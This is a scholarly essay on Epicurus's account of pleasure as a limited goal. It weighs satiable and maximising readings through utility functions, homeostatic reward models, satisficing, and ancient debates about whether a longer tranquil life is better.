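A tranquil person enjoys being healthy and no longer afraid, partly by comparison with his own past and with other people's troubles. Lucretius describes looking down from a height on people who struggle day and night for rank and wealth. Voorhoeve compares this pleasure, which can sound smug, with a woman's joy at an easy pregnancy when she knows how often pregnancies go wrong, though she need not be glad that others suffer. The tranquil person is also proud of having got rid of his fears by his own reasoning. He feels secure because he has what he needs and expects to keep it. He feels in control of his life,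 and Voorhoeve cites psychological research connecting a sense of control with happiness and resilience to setbacks. He can also be fully absorbed in what he is doing.

On Voorhoeve's account, a tranquil person has no need to look for pleasure because he already has plenty. This is a good answer to the Cyrenaics, who compared freedom from pain to the condition of a corpse, since a corpse has no pleasures. It also answers Cicero's complaint that Epicurus tells us to seek pleasure and then says that we don't need it once we are free from pain.

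Voorhoeve's position requires him to give up pure hedonism. He imagines a man who believes, for no good reason, that the gods love him and will keep him from harm. By luck the man lives pleasantly and dies happy, expecting heaven. Voorhoeve says the man's life is good but not excellent, because he did not reach peace of mind through reason. He admits this is an unorthodox reading of Epicurus, whom most scholars take to have valued reason only as a means to pleasure.

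The five pleasures also don't explain why pleasure would stop growing once pain is gone. They explain why a tranquil life is pleasant, but pride, control and absorption all come in degrees, and an evening with an old friend is usually more absorbing than one spent mending a fence. Voorhoeve says that the tranquil life is excellent and more worth choosing than typical lives, which are full of worry, and that making it longer would not make it better (see "Whether more time in tranquillity makes a life better"). He does not claim to rank all lives by their pleasure, so one could accept his whole account and think that some tranquil days are more pleasant than others.

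### Is the ceiling a finding or a decision?

Suppose a healthy man with no worries sits in his garden for an hour. Then a friend plays the flute for an hour, and afterwards the man says he enjoyed the second hour more. An Epicurean can reply that the man's pleasure varied and he is mistaking the variety for an increase, or that he must have been slightly bored in the first hour and so was not free from pain. It is hard to think of anything the man could say that would count against the claim that pleasure stops growing when pain is gone. To that extent, the claim is a decision to measure pleasure by whether any need is left unmet, not by how strong the feeling is.

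Some of the claims around it are empirical claims about people that could be false. Perhaps people without pain or fear do not feel especially good. Perhaps the man will miss the flute when his friend has gone home, and start to need it. Voorhoeve himself says he has not provided the evidence needed to support the claim that tranquil lives are more pleasant than ordinary ones.

Even if Epicurus's limit on pleasure reflects a decision about how to measure it, that decision can be sensible. A patient who has fully recovered from a broken leg may go on to run races, but he does not become more recovered. If Epicurus meant pleasure in something like that sense, then it does stop growing once pain is gone, which is not very surprising. But "the greatest pleasure" then no longer means what most people would expect, and this sense of pleasure does not explain why someone should care more about being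 recovered than about running races.

The ceiling also leaves open what the man would do to hear the flute. Konstan mentions an argument by Raphael Woolf that an Epicurean who is sure a little will always be enough should still choose plenty when it is available. But it is not obvious why he should, if the pleasure is equally great either way. If the man would walk a mile to hear the flute, with no pain to escape by going, then he ranks one painless evening above another, whatever he says about the amount of pleasure in each. Writing Epicurus's ceiling as a utility function requires deciding whether he would go.

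## The case that Epicurus describes a goal that can be filled

On the satiable reading of Epicurus, the man in the garden would not walk a mile to hear the flute if the walk tired him at all. An evening without pain or fear already fulfils his goal, so the music cannot make up for sore feet. If the flute player lives next door, the man's goal gives him no reason to prefer going or staying.

KD 21 is the best evidence for this reading. Epicurus says there that a man who understands the limits of life knows how easy it is to get what removes the pain of want and what makes his whole life complete, and so has no need of things that involve struggle. He is talking about a whole life rather than a single meal, and he concludes that a man who knows the limit can stop competing for more. According to KD 15, the limit is within reach because the wealth that nature requires is itself limited and easy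 to get. At LM 130 Epicurus adds that plain food gives as much pleasure as a luxurious diet once the pain of want has gone. So past the limit, neither better things nor more of them increase pleasure.

In VS 25 Epicurus turns this into a way of measuring wealth. He says that poverty is great wealth if we measure it by the goal of nature, and that wealth without a limit is great poverty. The saying has support outside the Vatican collection. *VS25* (Don, 2023) sets the Greek beside a letter in which the Roman Stoic Seneca quotes the same saying and adds that nature's law requires us only to keep off hunger, thirst and cold.

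In a University of Exeter thesis, Toby Sherman argues that if pleasure is the absence of pain, a person with no unmet desire has perfect pleasure, and from there "the only way is down". Acquiring a new desire and then satisfying it only brings the person back to where they were. Sherman therefore thinks it is incoherent, not just risky, to pursue more pleasure by multiplying desires. Long passages of the thesis appear in kochiekoch's *Toby Sherman's Ancient Guide To Modern Well-being* (2022), a thread on a forum for modern Epicureans.

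A forum member called Cassius objected that this would leave a good Epicurean with no more chocolate or hugs. That does not follow, because someone who gains nothing from chocolate need not lose anything by eating it. His better argument is that Epicurus set the limit in KD 3 only to answer Plato, and never meant it to replace pleasure as people ordinarily feel it. Even if he is right, answering Plato did not require Epicurus to say how easily people can get what they need, as he does in KD 15 and KD 21 when he discusses wealth and effort.

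### The goal as a function

The satiable reading fits in one line of mathematics. Let n be what a person needs and x what he has. His utility is then

u(x) = min(x, n) / n

where min(x, n) means the smaller of the two numbers. For the baker's customer n is thirty coins, so with fifteen his utility is one half, with thirty it is 1, and with three hundred it is still 1.

Dividing by n does not affect his choices, since it scales every outcome's utility by the same factor. The division expresses VS 25, in which Epicurus compares rich and poor. A man with three thousand coins who believes he needs three hundred thousand has a utility of 0.01. The higher he sets his need, the closer his utility comes to zero, and in that sense wealth without a limit is poverty. Decision theorists do not usually compare one person's utility with another's, so this comparison is Epicurus's addition.

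On this formula, you can help a man with fifteen coins by giving him fifteen more or by getting him to need less. O'Keefe (2016), in *The Epicureans on happiness, wealth, and the deviant craft of property management*, cites Epicurus's advice to make somebody wealthy by reducing his desires, not by giving him money. Reducing desires can only lower the part of n that comes from opinion, since a man on half rations will starve whatever he thinks. Sherman suggests trying to reduce even the necessary desires, but Epicurus would probably have disagreed, since he warns in VS 63 that simple living has a limit too.

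A low n also protects a person when supplies fall. Suppose one man needs thirty coins and another has come to need a hundred. If both have a hundred, both are at 1. If both drop to fifty, the first is still at 1 and the second is at one half.

The formula simplifies Epicurus in two ways. It contains a single need, whereas he lists several, and a man with a year's bread but no cloak is still cold. One could account for this by calculating the fraction of each need that is met and using the lowest. The formula also makes pleasure rise in a straight line up to the limit, although Epicurus nowhere says that half the bread gives half the pleasure. Neither simplification affects the maximum pleasure.

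### Four properties of a bounded goal

Bounded utility, meaning utility that never exceeds some finite number, covers goals that lead to very different behaviour. It helps to separate four properties:

1. Utility has a finite upper bound.
2. Some outcome reaches the bound.
3. Reaching it is cheap.
4. An agent at the bound gains nothing from more time there, or from more certainty of staying there.

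Suppose a man's satisfaction is 1 − e^(−x), where x is the number of months of food he has in store and e is about 2.718. His satisfaction never reaches 1, however much food he has. One month's food gives 0.632, three months' gives 0.950 and five months' gives 0.993. Each further month adds a little, so he always wants more. He may still stop working if he counts the labour of storing another month's food as a loss of, say, 0.01. The fifth month adds 0.012 and is worth the trouble, while the sixth adds 0.004 and is not. Only the labour stops him. If somebody else did the work, he would have barns filled for ever, whereas the baker's customer would not care how many barns he had.

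Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, borrows a case from the philosopher John Pollock in which an immortal owns a bottle of wine that keeps improving. On any day he would do better to wait one more, so there is no best day to drink it. A ceiling on the wine's quality would not help him if the wine only approached it. If the quality after t days were 1 − e^(−t), for example, it would still always be better to wait. He needs a wine that reaches its best, which he can then drink on that day or any later one.

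A goal can also have a limit that someone could reach only with enormous resources. A man who wants to be king of Persia, and would want nothing after that, has a satiable goal, but he needs an army to fulfil it.

Epicurus's texts support a finite bound (KD 3, KD 15) and, with one awkward exception, a bound that human beings can reach. The exception is in Diogenes Laertius, who reports just before he copies out the *Letter to Menoeceus* that there are two sorts of happiness, the highest, which the gods enjoy and which cannot increase, and another that can gain and lose pleasures. If human beings only ever have the second sort, they never reach the bound. At the end of the letter, however, Epicurus promises Menoeceus that if he practises day and night he will live as a god among men. Diogenes's line may describe people who have not yet reached that state. Epicurus's own promise should count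 for more than a one-sentence summary, though the summary still has no certain explanation.

The evidence is strongest for the claim that the goal is cheap, since Epicurus says so in KD 15, KD 21 and LM 130. According to Seneca, whom O'Keefe (2020) cites in *Epicurean Advice for the Modern Consumer*, Epicurus boasted that he could be fed for less than an obol, a coin worth a sixth of a drachma, while his disciple Metrodorus, who had made less progress, needed a whole one. Although the goal takes little money, O'Keefe points out that nobody finds a simple life satisfying just by deciding to. People have to get used to it, and they can get used to extravagance in the same way.

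The capped function does not settle whether more certainty is worth having. Suppose one granary holds enough grain to feed the customer but has a one in ten chance of burning down. His expected utility is 0.9. A second granary, which would burn independently of the first, raises it to 0.99, and a third to 0.999. With k granaries it is 1 − 0.1^k, or about 1 − e^(−2.3k). The customer's goal has a limit he can reach, but once fire is possible he has the same reason to keep building as the man with the barns. He could stop if the function also included Voorhoeve's threshold, below which a risk no longer worries a calm person.

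The function also doesn't include time. If we add up the customer's utility day by day, thirty days at the limit total 30 and sixty days total 60, so a longer life is always better. If we take the average, both come to 1. Epicurus says in KD 19 that limited and unlimited time contain equal pleasure, which rules out simple adding, but scholars dispute what he meant.

O'Keefe uses an example about savings to raise the question of certainty. If $10,000 lets someone know that he can pay for food and rent for a year, $1,000,000 would seem better still, because it could last him for life. O'Keefe answers from VS 67, the saying about servitude to crowds or kings, which also says that a free man who came into great wealth by luck would share it to win his neighbours' goodwill. Epicurus doesn't deny here that the extra safety is worth something, but he thinks it isn't worth the servitude needed to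 earn the million. The man who gets rich by luck exchanges his wealth for goodwill, which is itself a kind of safety.

| Property | A goal that lacks it | Evidence that Epicurus's goal has it |
|---|---|---|
| Finite upper bound | one point for every coin, without end | KD 3, KD 15 |
| Some outcome reaches the bound | 1 − e^(−x) | KD 21, VS 33, LM 135; the two sorts of happiness tell against it |
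| Reaching it is cheap | becoming king of Persia | KD 15, KD 21, LM 130, VS 25 |
| No gain from more time or certainty | the capped function, if we add up days or multiply by probabilities | KD 19 and 20 on time; disputed |

### Philodemus on having a little more

Philodemus, an Epicurean of the first century BC, seems to have thought that having more than the limit requires could still be slightly better. His treatise *On Property Management* survives in damaged papyri from Herculaneum. In the introduction to her translation, Tsouna (2012) explains that he gave the philosopher a "measure" of wealth, which covers his natural needs. Having this measure is better than being poor, though Philodemus says the difference is small. Within that range, more may be better than less because of the serenity and comfort it brings. He says that we naturally desire more goods, and that the philosopher should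 accept extra possessions if they come to him blamelessly and without effort.

The satiable reading can explain some of this. An agent can be indifferent to a gift and still accept it when doing so has no downside. Serenity sounds like more certainty, which is the disputed property again. Some of the extra wealth goes to other people. Philodemus says a man with friends should save more, so that they will have something to live on after his death, and a man without friends can relax. The need n therefore depends on how many people he cares for. Comfort is harder to explain, because if a softer bed is a little better than a hard one that does not hurt, pleasure can grow after pain has gone. Philodemus may have been accommodating his readers, who included very rich Romans such as his patron Piso.

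He does not recommend unlimited wealth. He contrasts the philosopher with the traditional manager, who has an obsessive zeal for "the more and the less" and is distressed by every loss. Because this manager wants as much revenue as possible, he often puts all his money into one kind of possession and sometimes ends up in utter poverty. The baker's customer and the worrier differed in the same way over the coin toss.

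Philodemus also defended the measure of wealth against people who thought it too high. The Cynics, philosophers who lived as beggars, held that wealth brings trouble and that it is better to get by from day to day. Metrodorus had answered that wealth, like health, takes some effort to look after but causes far more distress when it is missing. Epicurean need therefore includes some provision for the future as well as food for today.

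### The set-point model

Neuroscience has a model of appetite with a limit of a similar kind. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe an animal's bodily state by a list of quantities, such as temperature and blood sugar, each of which has an ideal value. The ideal values together make up the set point. D(t) is the distance of the animal's state from the set point at time t, and the reward for what happens next is the fall in that distance:

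reward = D(t) − D(t+1)

Suppose a hungry animal starts at a distance of 10 and eats until the distance is 0. It gets a reward of 10. If it then goes hungry until the distance is 10 again, it gets a reward of −10, and another meal gives it 10 more. The total is 10, the same as if it had eaten once and stayed full. The steps in between always cancel out, so the rewards add up to D(start) − D(end), where D is the distance. The animal therefore gains nothing by making itself hungry in order to eat, which is a good answer to Callicles's defense of the leaking jars.

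Eating, going hungry and eating again gives the same total reward as eating once and staying full. Keramati and Gutkin note that an animal that counted all rewards equally would therefore have no reason to avoid dangerous hunger, since it could always make up the loss later. So they make later rewards count for less, multiplying each reward by γ, a number below 1, once for every step of delay. If γ is 0.9, the rewards in the example add up to 10 − 9 + 8.1 = 9.1, which is less than the 10 from eating once and staying full. They prove that, among paths that end at the set point, the one with the most discounted reward also has the smallest discounted total of distances from the set point.

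This proof bears on the ancient quarrel because it implies that an animal that seeks only relief will eat in the same way as one that seeks only to be well, provided that both discount the future. Reward in the model resembles pleasure in motion as Mitsis understands it, the relief of a need, and an animal that stays at its set point gets none. For Epicurus, being at that point is the greatest pleasure. He doesn't need to assume that the animal discounts the future, because he thinks hunger is bad for as long as it lasts.

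An animal at its set point may also have plenty to do. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, rats received a daily injection of alcohol after a signal, and the alcohol lowered their body temperature. Over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the rats got the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had evidently learned to warm themselves in advance. A simulated animal that followed the model learned to do the same. Epicurus's wise man likewise provides for the future, and can do so without wanting more than he needs.

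The model and the capped function differ past the limit. In the model, an animal that drinks beyond its set point is worse off because it is moving away from that point again. Under the capped function, the customer with three hundred coins is as well off as before. The model is therefore right for eating and drinking, while the capped function is right for money.

Very tasty food creates a further difficulty. Keramati and Gutkin model it by adding a fixed bonus, T, to the reward for each portion. Their simulated animal's appetite still has a limit, but the animal eats past its set point and settles at a higher level. If D is the square of the gap between the animal's state and the set point, the bonus raises that level by T/2K, where K is the nourishment in a portion. Epicurus cannot allow a honey cake even a small bonus, because the customer would then have a reason to go on eating after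 his hunger had gone.

The model also covers only rewards for which the body has a regulating system. Keramati and Gutkin say that extending it to social rewards and novelty remains a challenge. Later work such as *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* is still about eating. The model therefore suits pleasures of restoration, such as relieving hunger, thirst and cold. It doesn't cover friendship or freedom from the fear of death, so it leaves out the more important half of Epicurus's goal.

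### Modest wants and settling for less

Schmidtz distinguishes satisficing from moderation. Satisficing is a rule for when to stop looking. A satisficer in a cafeteria takes the first meal that is nutritious and tasty enough, while an optimiser goes on to the end of the line, or until he runs out of time, and then takes the best. Moderation concerns how much a person wants in the first place. A satisficer can have immoderate standards, such as being a millionaire by thirty, and an optimiser can be moderate, if a modest bundle of goods satisfies her as fully as possible. The baker's customer is a moderate optimiser, so his contentment with thirty coins need not mean that he is only making the best of things.

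Schmidtz developed the distinction in reply to Michael Slote, who thought that a modest person could rationally accept a good price for his house even if waiting for a better one carried no cost or risk. Schmidtz imagines that the seller gets two satisfactory offers at once, one of $200,000 and one of $210,000, and prefers the larger. The seller can't justify taking the smaller offer by saying it is satisfactory, because the larger one is too.

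This objection does not apply to the customer if he turns down three hundred coins and takes thirty, since he does not think three hundred would be better. Epicurus therefore does not need to side with Slote. The objection would apply to Philodemus's philosopher if he thought a little more was a little better and still refused it for no reason. But Philodemus tells him to accept what comes without effort, and the philosopher has a reason to refuse anything that takes trouble to get.

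Schmidtz thinks satisficing can still be sensible as a means. Finding the best toothpaste is not worth an afternoon, and a person who never stops looking for a better house never enjoys living in one. The owner of the ever-improving wine has to pick a day to drink it, perhaps New Year's Eve, although it would be better the next day. The customer can tell when he has enough bread without having to pick a stopping point.

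People can also have reasons to cultivate modest wants. Schmidtz suggests that a person who wants less money has more time for her children and her health, and that a moderate life may be less distracting and more thoughtful than an extravagant one. Epicurus gives similar reasons at LM 131 for getting used to simple food. He says it is enough for health, makes a man ready for the necessary business of life, puts him in a better condition to enjoy an occasional feast, and frees him from fear of fortune. These are reasons about how a whole life goes. A man who trains himself to want little money because his life will then go as well as it can is moderate about money, but he may still be trying to get the most he can out of his life.

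## The case that Epicurus still maximises tranquillity

Epicurus tells Menoeceus that we do everything in order to be free from pain and fear (LM 128). If he means this literally, bread, money and good company are worth having only for the freedom they bring, and training oneself to want little is also a means to that freedom. On the maximising reading, the wise man wants as much tranquillity and freedom from bodily pain as he can get over the rest of his life.

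The ceiling on pleasure is compatible with maximising tranquillity. A pupil who wants as many marks as possible in an exam marked out of a hundred stops at a hundred only because there are no more marks to get. If he has ten minutes left and is unsure of an answer, he will check it, and if he has another exam tomorrow, he will want a hundred in that one too.

Both readings can make the wise man a maximiser in the technical sense, since the baker's customer also takes the option with the highest expected utility. The readings differ in what the utility measures. A defender of the maximising reading can accept that pleasure has an upper limit, that people can reach it and that reaching it is easy. He rejects only the remaining property of a bounded goal, that a person at the limit gains nothing from more time there or more certainty of staying.

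### Weighing pleasures against pains

The best evidence for the maximising reading is LM 129–130, where Epicurus weighs pleasures against later pains. He adds that we must judge such matters by measuring one thing against another, and that we sometimes treat a good thing as bad and a bad thing as good. Annas (1987) points out in *Epicurus on Pleasure and Happiness* that this looks very like the calculus of the English utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, who proposed to rank pleasures by such things as strength, length and consequences. On this reading, no pleasure would always be worth choosing, since any pleasure could have bad enough consequences to outweigh it.

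Epicurus seems to have applied the same test to virtue. According to Diogenes Laertius, he held that we choose the virtues for the sake of pleasure, as we take medicine for the sake of health. Annas quotes a blunter fragment, in which Epicurus says we should honour the virtues if they produce pleasure and otherwise leave them alone. He would not have put it that way if he had valued anything besides pleasure for its own sake.

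Epicurus gives no example with numbers, so this one is invented. Suppose a man has a bladder stone that causes an attack every few months, and he dreads the next one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Epicurus thought some fears perfectly legitimate, and this is one that philosophy alone won't remove. Surgery to remove the stone would cause ten days of severe pain but end the attacks. Let a day without pain or fear count as 1, a day with the stone as 0.6 and a day of recovery as 0.1.

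If the man has T days to live, he gets 0.6T by keeping the stone. If he has it removed, he gets a total of 1 for the ten bad days and T − 10 for the rest, or T − 9 in all. Surgery is better if T is more than 22.5. With ten years (3,650 days) left, the totals are 2,190 without surgery and 3,641 with it, so he should have the surgery. With twenty days left, they are 12 and 11, so he should keep the stone. A man who considered only today would refuse the surgery in either case.

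The arithmetic also leads to a choice that few people would make. Suppose the operation works only once in two hundred times and otherwise leaves him as he was. He loses 5 points over the ten days (half a point each), while the chance of a cure is worth 0.4 × 3,640 ÷ 200, or about 7.3. By this arithmetic, he should accept ten days of agony for a one in two hundred chance of a cure. A defender could avoid this result by counting a day of agony as far below zero, but nothing in Epicurus tells us whether to count it that way.

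On the satiable reading, the man should also have the surgery if he has ten years ahead of him, because he has not yet reached his limit. He can add up what each day lacks. If he keeps the stone, he falls short by 0.4 a day, or 0.4T in total, and if he has surgery, he falls short by 0.9 on each of ten days, or 9 in total. Surgery is again better if T is more than 22.5. Counted this way, the length of a pain matters, but an extra tranquil day adds nothing.

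Mitsis reports Cicero's complaint that Epicurus comforts people by saying that severe pains are short, yet denies that pleasure becomes greater by lasting longer. Epicurus could consistently hold both views if he counted only shortfalls. But then a man with an incurable stone would do best to die at once, since each further day would make his total worse. Yet Epicurus says that the wise man does not reject life (LM 126), and he mocks people who claim that it would be better to leave it. So LM 129–130 is good evidence that Epicurus weighed pains and pleasures over a whole future, but it doesn't settle whether extra tranquil days count toward the total.

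Mitsis raises a related problem. He argues that if pleasures in motion make no difference to how pleasant our lives are overall, Epicurus must say the same of passing pains, so having a tooth out would be equally pleasant overall with or without an anaesthetic. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with LM 129, where Epicurus calls all pain an evil. Both ways of calculating give the man with the stone a reason to want an anaesthetic, which suggests that some form of calculation is closer to Epicurus's view than Mitsis allows.

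### Which kind of happiness the wise man has

Diogenes Laertius (10.121) distinguishes two sorts of happiness, the gods' sort and the sort that can gain and lose pleasures. If the human sage has only the second sort, he can always do a little better and should presumably try, so a maximiser would always have more to do.

This would prove more than a defender of the maximising reading wants, because it would remove the limit on pleasure for human beings. The limit in KD 18 plainly applies to people with bodies that get hungry. Epicurus also does not seem to have ranked one sage above another. Mitsis says that Epicurus avoids allowing degrees in their happiness, so that a person is either happy or not.

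Seneca supports the same conclusion in a letter that Epicurus Today's *The Full Cup Model* quotes. He argues that a body free from pain and a soul free from disturbance are complete goods, that complete goods do not increase, and that further delights only season them. Seneca was a Stoic with his own reasons for wanting the highest good to be complete, but here he works from Epicurus's account of the goal.

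The sage may reach the same happiness as the gods without always keeping it, though no ancient text confirms this. Nothing can be added to his happiness at its height, but he loses some pleasure when he falls ill and regains it when he recovers. This reading is better than assigning the second sort of happiness to people who are still learning, which would fit Epicurus's promise to Menoeceus but overlooks that a sage, unlike a god, can fall ill.

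If that is right, 10.121 gives modest support to the maximising reading. The wise man has no reason to look for a higher pleasure, but he does have to protect the pleasure he has. Epicurus tells both the young and the old to practise philosophy (LM 122) and tells Menoeceus to practise day and night (LM 135), which a god wouldn't need to do.

### What kind of hedonist Epicurus was

Whether "maximise" is the right verb also depends on the role Epicurus thought pleasure plays in human life. Modern scholars often discuss this in terms that come from Henry Sidgwick. A psychological hedonist thinks that people always pursue pleasure, and an ethical hedonist thinks that they ought to (Epicurus Today, *Was Epicurus a Psychological Hedonist, an Ethical Hedonist, Both, or Neither?*).

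Much of the dispute is about KD 25, where Epicurus says that if you do not refer each of your actions to nature's goal on every occasion, but turn to some other goal, your actions will not match your words. wbernys (2026), in *PD 25 meaning? by Woolf (2004)*, a thread on a forum for modern Epicureans, quotes two scholars who read this in opposite ways. Raphael Woolf thinks Epicurus is describing how people are motivated. You may say that you act for virtue, but you will still be acting "to maximise your freedom from pain and distress". John Cooper thinks Epicurus is warning his followers against drifting into the ethics of rival schools. A warning would be pointless unless people could act for some goal other than pleasure.

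If Woolf is right, everybody tries to maximise tranquillity, including the worrier who piles up money, and the wise man differs only in knowing how to achieve it. This fits the Stanford Encyclopedia's account, in which the mind maximises pleasure and the danger is that it miscalculates. It also answers Larry Waggle's objection, summarised by Epicurus Today, that a theory of what people inevitably pursue is not an ethical theory. Even if people can't help wanting to be free from distress, they may still need to learn that a fortune won't free them.

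But "maximise" is Woolf's word. The Greek verb in KD 25 means to refer or ascribe, and a person can refer everything he does to health without trying to be more than healthy. KD 25 commits Epicurus to a single goal but leaves open whether more of it is always better, as does Cooper's interpretation.

Epicurean arguments for pleasure do not settle the question either. Vogt describes Epicurus as arguing that we should pursue pleasure because we naturally do, which joins Sidgwick's two kinds of hedonism. *Diogenes of Oenoanda on Cyrenaic Hedonism* reconstructs a later version, in which the human good is whatever our natural desires aim for, and they aim for pleasure. But this argument concerns only natural desires, and according to KD 15 the wealth that nature requires is limited. If the good is what those desires aim for, there is no obvious reason to want more of it than would satisfy them.

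In *Epicurus on the Mental Telos* (2020), Wolfsdorf adds that the pleasure we are first drawn to differs in kind from the pleasure that makes up the fullest human life. An adult Epicurean is therefore not simply seeking more of what he wanted as a baby.

Dimas rejects the ethical half. In *Pleasure and Human Good in Epicurus*, he argues that Epicurus thought people are motivated by pleasure but did not think pleasure was the human good. On his reading, pleasure and pain are our only reliable means of finding out what is good for us, and what ultimately has value is the individual's own nature. If so, trying to maximise pleasure would be a mistake, like trying to get the best reading on a thermometer instead of trying to get well. Epicurus does say that we use feeling as the rule for judging every good thing (LM 129), which makes feeling sound like an instrument. But in the same passage he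 calls pleasure our first and native good, so Dimas has to explain away Epicurus's plainest words on the subject. Even if Dimas is right, a person might still want their nature to be in good condition for as long and as securely as possible.

Mitsis keeps pleasure as the goal but doubts that it alone can justify Epicurus's choices among pleasures. He thinks Epicurus judged pleasures by whether they meet the requirements that Greek philosophers set for happiness, which were that it be complete, self-sufficient and, for Epicurus, in our own control. Suppose someone will risk years of pain for a few intense thrills. Epicurus can object that these pleasures depend on luck, but the man may reply that they are worth the risk, and Mitsis sees no way to refute him by appeal to pleasure alone. The Cyrenaics pose a similar problem because they saw no reason to take trouble now for later satisfactions.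 To answer them, Epicurus needs the idea that happiness belongs to a whole life, which he cannot get from pleasure.

This is a problem for the calculation in the case of the stone. The man added up ten years of days, but pleasure alone gave him no reason to count the later days equally with today. If Mitsis is right, a pleasure either passes the real test or fails it, and "maximise" describes that poorly. Yet because happiness is required to be in our own control, someone might try to maximise their safety from luck instead. Mitsis thinks Epicurus has trouble explaining why such a person should stop.

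Annas objects to "maximise" because she thinks Epicurus offers a policy for a life, which works by changing our desires, rather than a procedure for deciding each act. She sees a possible sign of this in LM 135, where Epicurus says it is better to reason well and fail than to reason badly and succeed by luck. A person could accept this policy even if it brought him less pleasure than another would.

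A maximiser can agree with most of that. He judges a choice by its expected utility, so a foolish gamble that succeeds was still a bad choice. He may also adopt a policy because he expects it to work better than calculating every time. He has more trouble with the line just before, where Epicurus says that the misfortune of the wise is better than the prosperity of the fool, because it compares outcomes rather than the quality of the choices. To accept it, he must add that the prosperous fool is frightened and the unlucky sage is calm, which Epicurus probably believed.

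### Where the two readings part

The two readings predict the same conduct from a person who is free from pain and fear if nothing he can do will affect how long that condition lasts, how likely it is to last or what he will want later. All his options then have the same utility on either reading, so he has no reason to prefer one to another.

Epicurus's gods are in this position, since they are immortal and nothing troubles them (KD 1). Human beings never quite reach it, and for them the readings disagree about time, safety and the power to change oneself.

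Suppose a physician offers a tranquil man ten more untroubled years in return for a month of nausea. If he is maximising tranquillity over his life, he should accept. If his goal is already complete and more days do not make it more so, he has only the nausea to consider and should refuse. Epicurus's advice would depend on how he thought the parts of a life add up, which scholars dispute.

In the case of safety, suppose the man expects to live twenty years and has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing his tranquillity for good. He can expect about 18.0 tranquil years. A year of hard and anxious work would reduce the yearly risk to 0.1 per cent from then on. Even if he has no tranquillity that year, he can expect about 18.6 tranquil years, so a maximiser should do the work. A man with a satiable goal can decline if the original risk was already too small to worry him. Mitsis notes that too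 strong a desire for security can lead to a desire for money and power, and here it would begin with a correct calculation.

Epicurus held that the wise man feels a friend's torture no less than his own (VS 56), so having friends puts his calm at risk. If a drug could change him so that he was perfectly content without friends, a maximiser would have to take it whenever he expected more tranquillity that way. Mitsis sees a similar problem in Epicurus's own theory, since if happiness has to be entirely in our control, it is hard to see why we should not cut our desires to the barest minimum. Plato had already argued in the *Philebus* that a hedonist must call a contented jellyfish happy.

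The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that Epicurus could defend friendship by calculation, since only people who treat loyalty as a supreme value can feel secure in their friends. This defence works for people who need that security, but the drug would remove the need. The encyclopedia also gives a reason to doubt that calculation was all Epicurus had in mind, since he says that friendship began in usefulness but is to be chosen for its own sake (VS 23; the manuscripts have "is a virtue" instead of "is to be chosen"). A man who has already reached his goal does not need the drug. But if he would be just as free from pain and fear after taking it, his goal gives him no reason to refuse it, unless his friends matter to him for something besides the calm they bring.

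## Whether more time in tranquillity makes a life better

Suppose again that a physician offers a tranquil man ten more untroubled years in return for a month of nausea. Whether he should accept depends on whether those years would make his life better. Epicurus discusses time in maxims KD 19 to 21, and on the most natural reading he thinks the extra years would not improve the man's life.

### Equal pleasure in finite and infinite time

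Epicurus says in KD 19 that unlimited time and limited time afford equal pleasure, if we measure the limits of pleasure by reason. He explains in KD 20 that the body takes pleasure to have no limit and would need unlimited time to get it all. But the mind works out what the body's goal is and where it stops, drives out fears about eternity, and so achieves a complete life that no longer needs unlimited time. The mind still does not shun pleasure, and even at death it lacks nothing of the best life.

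The length of a pleasure matters to someone who goes by appetite alone. A man enjoying his dinner feels only that he would like it to go on. He has to think to see that what he wanted was to stop being hungry, and that he has already done so.

Epicurus's claim that an endless life and a short one hold "equal pleasure" could mean two things. He may mean only that the endless life would never reach a higher level of pleasure, just as a room kept at twenty degrees is no warmer after a week than after an hour. Or he may mean that the total is the same, so that a hundred good days contain no more pleasure than ten, which is much harder to believe. A. A. Long and David Sedley choose the first reading, which lets Epicurus agree that a long happy life is better than a short happy one.

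Mitsis, in *Epicurus on Death and the Duration of Life*, objects that if more time in tranquillity made a life better, the people who live best would lose something valuable by dying, which would ruin Epicurus's case that death is nothing to us. He also cites LM 126, where Epicurus compares time to food and says that the wise man wants the most pleasant time, not the longest. Mitsis thinks the comparison shows that Epicurus had quantities in mind.

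The comparison with food proves little, since someone who prefers a small good meal to a large bad one may still prefer a large good meal to a small good one. The end of KD 20 is better evidence for Mitsis's reading. Epicurus denies there that a man falls short of the best life by dying, but the man would fall short if ten more good years would have improved his life.

### Cicero's objection

Cicero argues in *On Moral Ends* (2.87–88) that a hedonist cannot consistently claim that time adds nothing to happiness. Someone who thinks virtue is the only good can claim this, because virtue is complete once a person has it. But if pleasure is what makes people happy, a longer pleasure ought to be worth more, just as a longer pain is worse. Cicero adds that if time makes no difference, Jupiter lives for ever but is no happier than Epicurus. He thinks this is absurd, but Epicurus seems to have believed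 it. In a letter to his mother, which Mitsis quotes, Epicurus says that while he is alive he knows joy to the same degree as the gods.

Modern philosophers have repeated the objection. In *What is your life worth?*, Broome (2008) says that Epicurus's hedonism implies that death normally harms you. He accepts that there is no time at which death harms you, but thinks it may harm you anyway.

Rosenbaum (1990), in *Epicurus on Pleasure and the Complete Life*, answers Cicero by comparing static pleasure to complete health. If complete health were the greatest good, a woman who had it today would have all of it, and another year would not make her healthier. Rosenbaum thinks Cicero had in mind pleasures in motion, which can perhaps always become more intense. He also denies that if pain grows with time, pleasure must too. A man's thirst gets worse the longer it lasts, but once he has drunk enough,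 his freedom from thirst does not grow.

The example of thirst shows only that pain can become stronger with time. Ten days of a headache that never gets stronger are still worse than one day of it, which is enough for Cicero's argument. Rosenbaum still needs to explain why days of pain should add up when days without pain do not. He could count only shortfalls, but under that rule a man with an incurable stone should die at once.

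David Furley raised a simpler difficulty. It may be irrational to want *greater* health when you are completely healthy, he says, but it is not irrational to want *more* of it. Rosenbaum agrees, but replies that a desire can have no reason behind it without being irrational. Most people would choose fifty completely pleasant years over twenty-five. In his view, this shows what they prefer, not that anything is wrong with a person who lacks the preference.

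That is logically correct, but Epicurus expects the wise man to provide for the future. If the value of tranquillity gives him no reason to have it next winter, it is unclear why he should store grain.

### Lucretius on the time before birth

Furley also complained that Epicurus's claim about time was dogma without argument. Mitsis finds an argument for it in Lucretius, who says that the ages before our birth mirror the time after our death. We do not mind having missed those ages, he reasons, so we should not mind missing the later ones.

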